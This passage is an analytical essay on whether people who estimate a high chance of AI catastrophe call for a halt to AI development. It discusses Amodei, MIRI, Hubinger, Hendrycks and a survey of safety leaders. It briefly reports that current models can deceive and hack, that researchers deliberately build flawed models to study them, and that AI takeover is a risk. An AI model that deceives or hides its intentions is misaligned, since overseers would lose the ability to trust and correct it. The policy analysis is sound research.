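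Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so he is proposing a slowdown.

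He thinks the pause the Future of Life Institute wanted in 2023 made little sense because researchers had nothing useful to do with the time. He writes that studying the alignment of that period's AI was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Today's models can act on their own, deceive and hack, so there is much more to learn from them. If slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities, he believes alignment work could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong.

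That belief would also support a halt, at least on the survival test. If his 25% is read loosely as the risk of catastrophe without a halt, a two-year halt could make up for the other dangers by lowering that risk by less than one percentage point, and he expects a year or two to lower it by much more. His reasons for refusing a halt must therefore lie outside that test.

He gives them in the November essay, where he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the danger that authoritarian states would get there first, the great benefits of AI, and his belief that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But a person can think that safe AI is possible and still put the chance of failure at 25%, so his condition for stopping could remain unmet at a risk that Hinton finds intolerable. In an essay earlier in 2026,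 which Mowshowitz discusses in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also criticised people who had called for "extreme actions" without enough evidence. Of the people in the table, he comes closest to holding that a halt requires near-certainty, although he never names a threshold.

He also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes much the same complaint about p(doom), but the two draw opposite conclusions about which choices would be enough to prevent disaster.

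Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the argument about authoritarian states counts only against a pause that leaves them out. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If so, his objection is about feasibility, and a good treaty would remove it. If not, he must think that the benefits and the prospects of building AI safely outweigh the danger even when nobody else can race ahead. Mowshowitz also says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how it would notice that it couldn't. He reports that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access that employees have.

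Altman agreed that AI companies need to pace frontier development, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Musk's company xAI had raised $20 billion to expand. A company that calls for everyone to slow down gives up little until somebody enforces the slowdown.

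### Who signs

People who sign open letters are not a random sample of people with moderate estimates. By the evening of 28 July, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the employees' letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and covered whole companies, so the shares among researchers may be quite different. Anthropic's higher share might reflect greater worry, or it might be because its chief executive and several founders had signed. The most alarmed employees may already have left, as Jacob Coxon did in September, and others may never have joined an AI company. Nobody knows whether the 96% who hadn't signed at the three companies disagreed with the letter, hadn't heard of it or were afraid to sign.

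A list of signatories can be misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 researchers are near-certain of catastrophe, 450 have moderate estimates and 500 have lower ones. If 60% of the near-certain group, 10% of the moderates and 1% of the rest sign a call for a halt, the list has 30 people who are near-certain, 45 moderates and five others. Moderates make up more than half of the list, although 90% of them did not sign.

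Real lists of signatories don't show the proportions, since most signatories have never published an estimate. The AI Impacts survey is better evidence about researchers in general, because the same people answered questions about both the danger and the pace of progress. Many of those who gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe did not want progress to slow down.

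## Checking the result against people with high estimates

MIRI's leaders were among the most pessimistic people in the field for years before they called for a halt. If a high estimate of catastrophe were enough to justify one, people who were nearly certain of catastrophe should have been calling for it all along. The leaders' estimate stayed high or rose while their recommendation changed, so the estimate alone can't have led them to ask for a halt.

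### Research against the odds

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. He later decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe.

MIRI's leaders didn't expect to succeed easily. A newspaper paraphrased Nate Soares in 2014 as seeing only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the participants struck him as cooperative and well informed, but later lost that hope. Yudkowsky recalls working hardest when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50%. Their estimates of the chance of failure in these years ranged from about 50% to 95%, and MIRI kept doing research.

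In 2017 MIRI began a largely unpublished programme to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the machine-learning methods that companies use. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly for the time they thought was left.

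MIRI then considered supporting a wider range of research approaches, committing to a new one, or reusing its old theories in a different form. It did not mention asking governments to stop AI development. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee said that, in their personal view, the research push of 2020 and 2021 was the right bet although it had produced essentially nothing.

### Near-zero odds and no call for a halt

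On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post saying that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that survival was unattainable. He suggested that people aim to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". Some readers wondered whether the post was an April Fool's joke. A colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the pessimism was real, though the title was a joke.

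Yudkowsky's "dignity" measures progress in log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling is worth one point. Going from a 0.1% chance of survival to 0.2% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%. The project that raises the chance of survival most also raises the log odds most, so the scale doesn't change which project is best. But it gives people a reason to keep working when they will probably fail.

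*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, accepts for the sake of argument that doom is very likely and that people should maximise the log odds. It still rejects the slogan as "demotivating and depressing".

Yudkowsky's scale also counts against reckless plans. A fall in the chance of survival from 5% to 4% lowers the score by 0.34, nearly as much as a fall from 80% to 75%, which lowers it by 0.42. In the earlier arithmetic on campaigning, a botched halt seemed to do little harm because it could add at most five percentage points to a 95% risk. Yudkowsky warned against defending unlikely schemes on the grounds that everyone is dead otherwise. He thought that such schemes usually do harm and draw resources away from better work.

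The post put the chance of catastrophe close to 100% but did not call for a halt. Yudkowsky wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off on their own, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. The colleague who had explained the joke recommended clearer thinking, more honest conversations, new approaches to alignment, and teams that could exploit an unexpected breakthrough.

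MIRI's staff did not all share its leaders' pessimism. Only five MIRI researchers had responded to a survey about a year earlier, and they put the probability that things would go badly at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Three of the five would therefore fall short of near-certainty.

### Why MIRI turned to governments

In a March 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, enforced by an international agreement. In an interview soon afterwards, he said he had assumed the idea had no popular support but might have been wrong, and that it seemed foolish not even to try to say what ought to be done.

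MIRI changed its strategy during that year and announced the change in January 2024. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If they wouldn't do that yet, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the laws and technology that would let them stop development later.

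Bourgon gave two reasons. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also gained hope that governments might act. The TIME article had been the magazine's most-read page for a week, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spoken out, and the leader of the US Senate had opened a forum by asking the participants, including Bourgon, for their p(doom). Bourgon still thought policy was "very unlikely to save us", but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to succeed.

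The order of events suggests that MIRI's new hope in governments mattered most. MIRI lost faith in its main research programme in 2020 but didn't call for a halt for more than two years, even when Yudkowsky put the chance of survival near zero. It called for one after the public had responded better than its leaders expected. The loss of hope in research probably mattered too, since MIRI would have had a reason to continue a promising programme. This is one organisation's explanation of its own decision. MIRI also expected powerful AI soon, and most of its researchers who answered a poll in late 2023 expected human-level AI within ten years.

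An example with invented numbers can show the effect of each change separately. Suppose that without any effort the risk is 95%. Research has a 4% chance of removing it, and a campaign has a 1% chance of getting a halt that would cut it in half. Research then lowers the risk by 3.8 points on average, and the campaign by about 0.5. If research's chance of success falls to 0.5%, the two are equally good. If the campaign's chance then rises to 3%, it lowers the risk by 1.4 points on average and is three times as good as research. The starting risk is 95% throughout, and as in the earlier choice between campaigns, the comparison would come out the same if it were 20%.

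*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, by MIRI's communications manager, gives the organization's new objective as "Shut it Down", meaning a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. The manager chose to speak bluntly to policymakers and their advisers, thinking a compromise law would achieve nothing, and left protests to other groups because they didn't suit MIRI's strengths.

A reader responded that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80% without a global pause, while the reader's own estimate was below 20%. The reader also expected AI to be very good for people now alive and complained that MIRI made no predictions that anyone could check before the disaster. This reader had a low estimate and opposed a halt, but the expected benefits to living people were a separate reason for opposing it.

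### What the halt is supposed to achieve

Someone nearly certain of catastrophe needs some reason to think that a halt would lower the risk, and people at MIRI have offered different ones. Bourgon wrote in 2024 that Yudkowsky and Soares thought humanity, at its present level of ability, should not try to align superintelligence. They wanted people to use the halt to enhance human intelligence, for instance by copying minds into computers, and to leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. One advantage is that regulators could tell more easily whether enhancement had succeeded than whether an AI was safe.

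Readers of the announcement disagreed about whether this could work. One asked whether extra effort would do more good in mind uploading than in campaigning, and thought the field should grow now so that its researchers would be ready to use a pause. Another replied that uploading was many decades away, while dangerous AI might be only a few years off. If so, the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want might have to last for decades, which would raise the chance that something else destroys civilisation in the meantime.

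MIRI's technical governance team published its draft international agreement in November 2025. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for ending the halt, including an alignment field that has solved problems for years, agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. They don't require that humans first become more intelligent. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want an agreement that can last longer.

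They argue for a global halt mainly because of rivals. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They would therefore ban keeping more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings.

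They would also ban some AI research, though they call such a ban controversial and normally a bad idea. By the estimate they use, better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given ability by two-thirds every year. A task that needs 16 chips today would need less than one after three years, so inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers. Most AI researchers, including many who work on safety, would find such a ban much harder to accept than a limit on large training runs.

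Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to agree to a halt, and propose starting with measures that build trust. So MIRI could recommend a halt even if it thought one unlikely, as long as it thought recommending one was more likely to help than anything else it could do.

### Hubinger and conditional pauses

Evan Hubinger spent three years as a research fellow at MIRI. While MIRI's leaders were abandoning their attempt to find new foundations, he was comparing 11 proposals for using something like existing methods to make advanced AI safe. MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about most such proposals. He then went to Anthropic, where his research has included deliberately building models with dangerous flaws to study them.

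In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Hubinger argued for responsible scaling policies, conditional commitments that Paul Christiano also supported. He wanted companies to adopt them first and governments to then make them law. For a model that might be able to take over, the developer would have to understand its workings well enough to rule out hidden intentions. If nobody could do that, developers would have to hold off on larger models.

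He thought pause advocacy was good for public support but too vague. He wanted anyone calling for a pause to say what would end it, and thought they could write that condition into a scaling policy. He sympathised with people who wanted a permanent stop but thought it wasn't "(yet) realistic", because companies and governments would have to give up something valuable immediately, whereas under a scaling policy they would give up only future gains. He even thought the best way to get a full stop would be a scaling policy with conditions no company could meet.

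By early 2025, a commenter found the plan less promising. They thought it unlikely that 80% of companies would have reasonable policies in the time available, and they didn't expect a voluntary promise to make a company stop until its AI was reasonably safe. Hubinger answered that government regulation had been part of his plan from the start. He disclosed that he had helped draft Anthropic's policy, and elsewhere he has told readers to keep his employment in mind when weighing his high opinion of the company.

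His estimate is less useful for testing whether near-certainty is enough. The 2023 post gives no probability, and the "over 10%" he gave in September 2026 does not show that he is near-certain. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he also sees no clear way to align superintelligent AI. He is better evidence that someone can take the danger very seriously, think present methods inadequate, and still prefer a conditional pause to a halt now.

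### Hendrycks and deterrence

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023. That year he put his p(doom) above 80%. In March 2025 he joined Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, in proposing a deterrence policy they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". Under this policy, a state that tried to gain dominance through superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres.

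*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the same dangerous abilities that would trigger it, and because states couldn't check that others were complying. It proposes deterrence instead, which can work without trust as long as a rival can find a project and damage it. If deterrence worked, it could hold back the most dangerous projects much as a treaty would, and MIRI's proposed treaty also relies on force as a last resort. But deterrence offers no agreed conditions for proceeding safely, and a state might attack a harmless project by mistake.

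Hendrycks gave his figure about two years before this proposal, so it may not reflect how worried he was when he recommended deterrence. An estimate above 80% is also not quite near-certainty. If he still held that estimate, he would be the clearest example outside MIRI of someone with a very high estimate whose main proposal was not a negotiated halt.

### Their reasons for recommending something else

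| Who and when | Estimate | Recommendation | Main reason for not calling for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's leaders, 2020 | very high, with no figure in that year's update | new alignment research | still hoped that some research might work |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | close to 100% | any work that raises the odds | expected other developers to carry on |
| Hubinger, 2023 | none at the time; over 10% in 2026 | conditional pauses, made law | a full stop was not yet realistic |
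| Hendrycks, 2025 | above 80% in 2023 | deterrence between states | states couldn't verify a moratorium |

Belief in research best explains MIRI's early years. As a reason not to call for a halt, it is weaker than it looks, because a halt would give researchers more time. Someone who relies on it must also think a halt is unachievable, or that it would stop the research that matters, as a ban on training larger models might.

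Doubts about feasibility influenced all four, but such doubts can change quickly, as Yudkowsky's did within a year. Hubinger's use of "yet" leaves open the possibility that his will change too. Public alarm alone wouldn't satisfy Hendrycks, who would also need a reliable way to inspect other countries.

Personal fit appears most clearly in a dissent that Bourgon included in the 2024 announcement. One member of MIRI's staff thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and doubted that campaigning would bring substantial regulation within one to three years. This person wanted MIRI to develop safety standards and better technical arguments for regulators. A reader raised a similar worry that staff hired for their technical knowledge and their hope of solving alignment might not be good at politics. Such reasons help a person or an organisation choose its work, but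 they don't bear on what governments should do.

None of the four gave as a reason for not campaigning that an effective worldwide halt would be a mistake. Their cases show that a very high estimate hasn't been enough to make people campaign for a halt, but they don't show that people who are nearly certain of catastrophe would refuse one if governments offered it. Refusing would make sense for someone who thought a halt would teach researchers nothing.

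People may also hold back their real views in public. MIRI's communications manager claimed that many people at more cautious organisations privately agree with MIRI but publish a weaker version of their views. In 2023, campaigners similarly accused supporters of responsible scaling of privately wanting all progress towards human-level AI to stop. Hubinger denied opposing pauses. If the accusations are even partly true, public recommendations understate how many people with high estimates want a halt.

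### What a survey of safety leaders asked

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, surveyed those who were going to attend and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. These respondents' estimates of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34% and the median of 25% already mentioned. Half of the estimates fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people (15%) gave 70% or more.

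The organisers asked whether the field should put more or less of its resources into various risks, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). They didn't ask whether AI development should halt. The risk that a group of people uses AI to seize power had the highest average, +0.78. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, because respondents who expected human-level AI after 2032 wanted fewer resources to go to that risk.

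These averages could mislead anyone looking for views on a halt, because someone who thinks an AI takeover very likely may still want the next dollar to go to a problem that fewer people work on. One critic also found the question unclear, because some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget and others a growing one.

Respondents could also pick up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth of 14. That fits MIRI's turn to policy, but people can advocate many policies other than a halt, and the list had no separate entry for a halt. One respondent wanted a category for a slowdown, pause or moratorium and would have given it "much more". The respondent admitted it would be hard to achieve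 but thought every plan to go ahead at full speed looked fragile.

Critics objected to the guest list. One said the organisers had chosen people partly because they already shared a particular set of views, which the critic guessed represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety. Before the meeting, the organisers had also recommended essays arguing for more work on human seizures of power, and the survey then found support for such work. An organiser agreed that the guests were a selected group but thought many had answered the survey before reading the essays or seeing the full agenda.

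Another critic named several groups with distinct views, including MIRI, PauseAI, academic machine learning and Anthropic. The critic thought a good test of diversity was whether the organisers had invited each group's sharpest critics of the consensus, and suggested Yudkowsky for MIRI and Hendrycks for academic machine learning. An attendee thought two or three of five such groups were decently represented. Who is missing matters a great deal for the question of a halt, because leaving out MIRI and PauseAI would remove many people who have high estimates and want a halt, while leaving out Anthropic's staff would remove many who are worried but don't want one.

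### How to test whether estimates determine policy

None of the surveys described so far reports how support for a halt varies with respondents' estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The summit's organisers found that people who expected human-level AI sooner tended to put the risk slightly higher, but they didn't report how risk estimates compared with views on resources. The AI Impacts survey comes closer, but preferring slower progress is not the same as supporting a halt.

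A proper test would put these questions to the same people:

1. How likely is an AI catastrophe, at any date, if nobody stops development?
2. How likely is it after an enforced worldwide halt of five years, and of 30 years?
3. How likely are governments to agree to such a halt and keep it, if people campaign for one?
4. If you could decide for the whole world, would you halt development now?
5. What should your own government do now, and what are you working on yourself?

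If a high estimate is enough, nearly everyone who answers "above 90%" to the first question should answer "yes" to the fourth, whatever their answer to the second. If the survival test describes people's reasoning better, support for a halt should depend on how far the second answer falls below the first. Doubts about feasibility should mostly affect the fifth answer. A survey that asked only the fifth question would have counted Yudkowsky in 2022 as opposing a halt or having no view.

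Such a survey would need many more than 59 people. At the rate found among the summit's guests, finding 50 people with estimates of 70% or more would take a sample of about 330, and people who are nearly certain of catastrophe would be even rarer. The researchers would have to recruit from the groups that the critics named and let people answer anonymously, since they might be unwilling to share their views in public.

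Even then, the people with high estimates would differ from the others in many ways. Researchers could deal with this by also giving respondents invented cases at random. The cases would vary the risk without a halt (20% or 95%), whether a halt cuts that risk in half or leaves it unchanged, and the chance that governments would keep the halt (5% or 50%). Comparing the recommendations would show how much each factor matters when the others stay the same. People might answer differently about real dangers, so it would also help to ask the same respondents again every year. MIRI's leaders changed their answer to the fifth question after answering the first much the same way for years.
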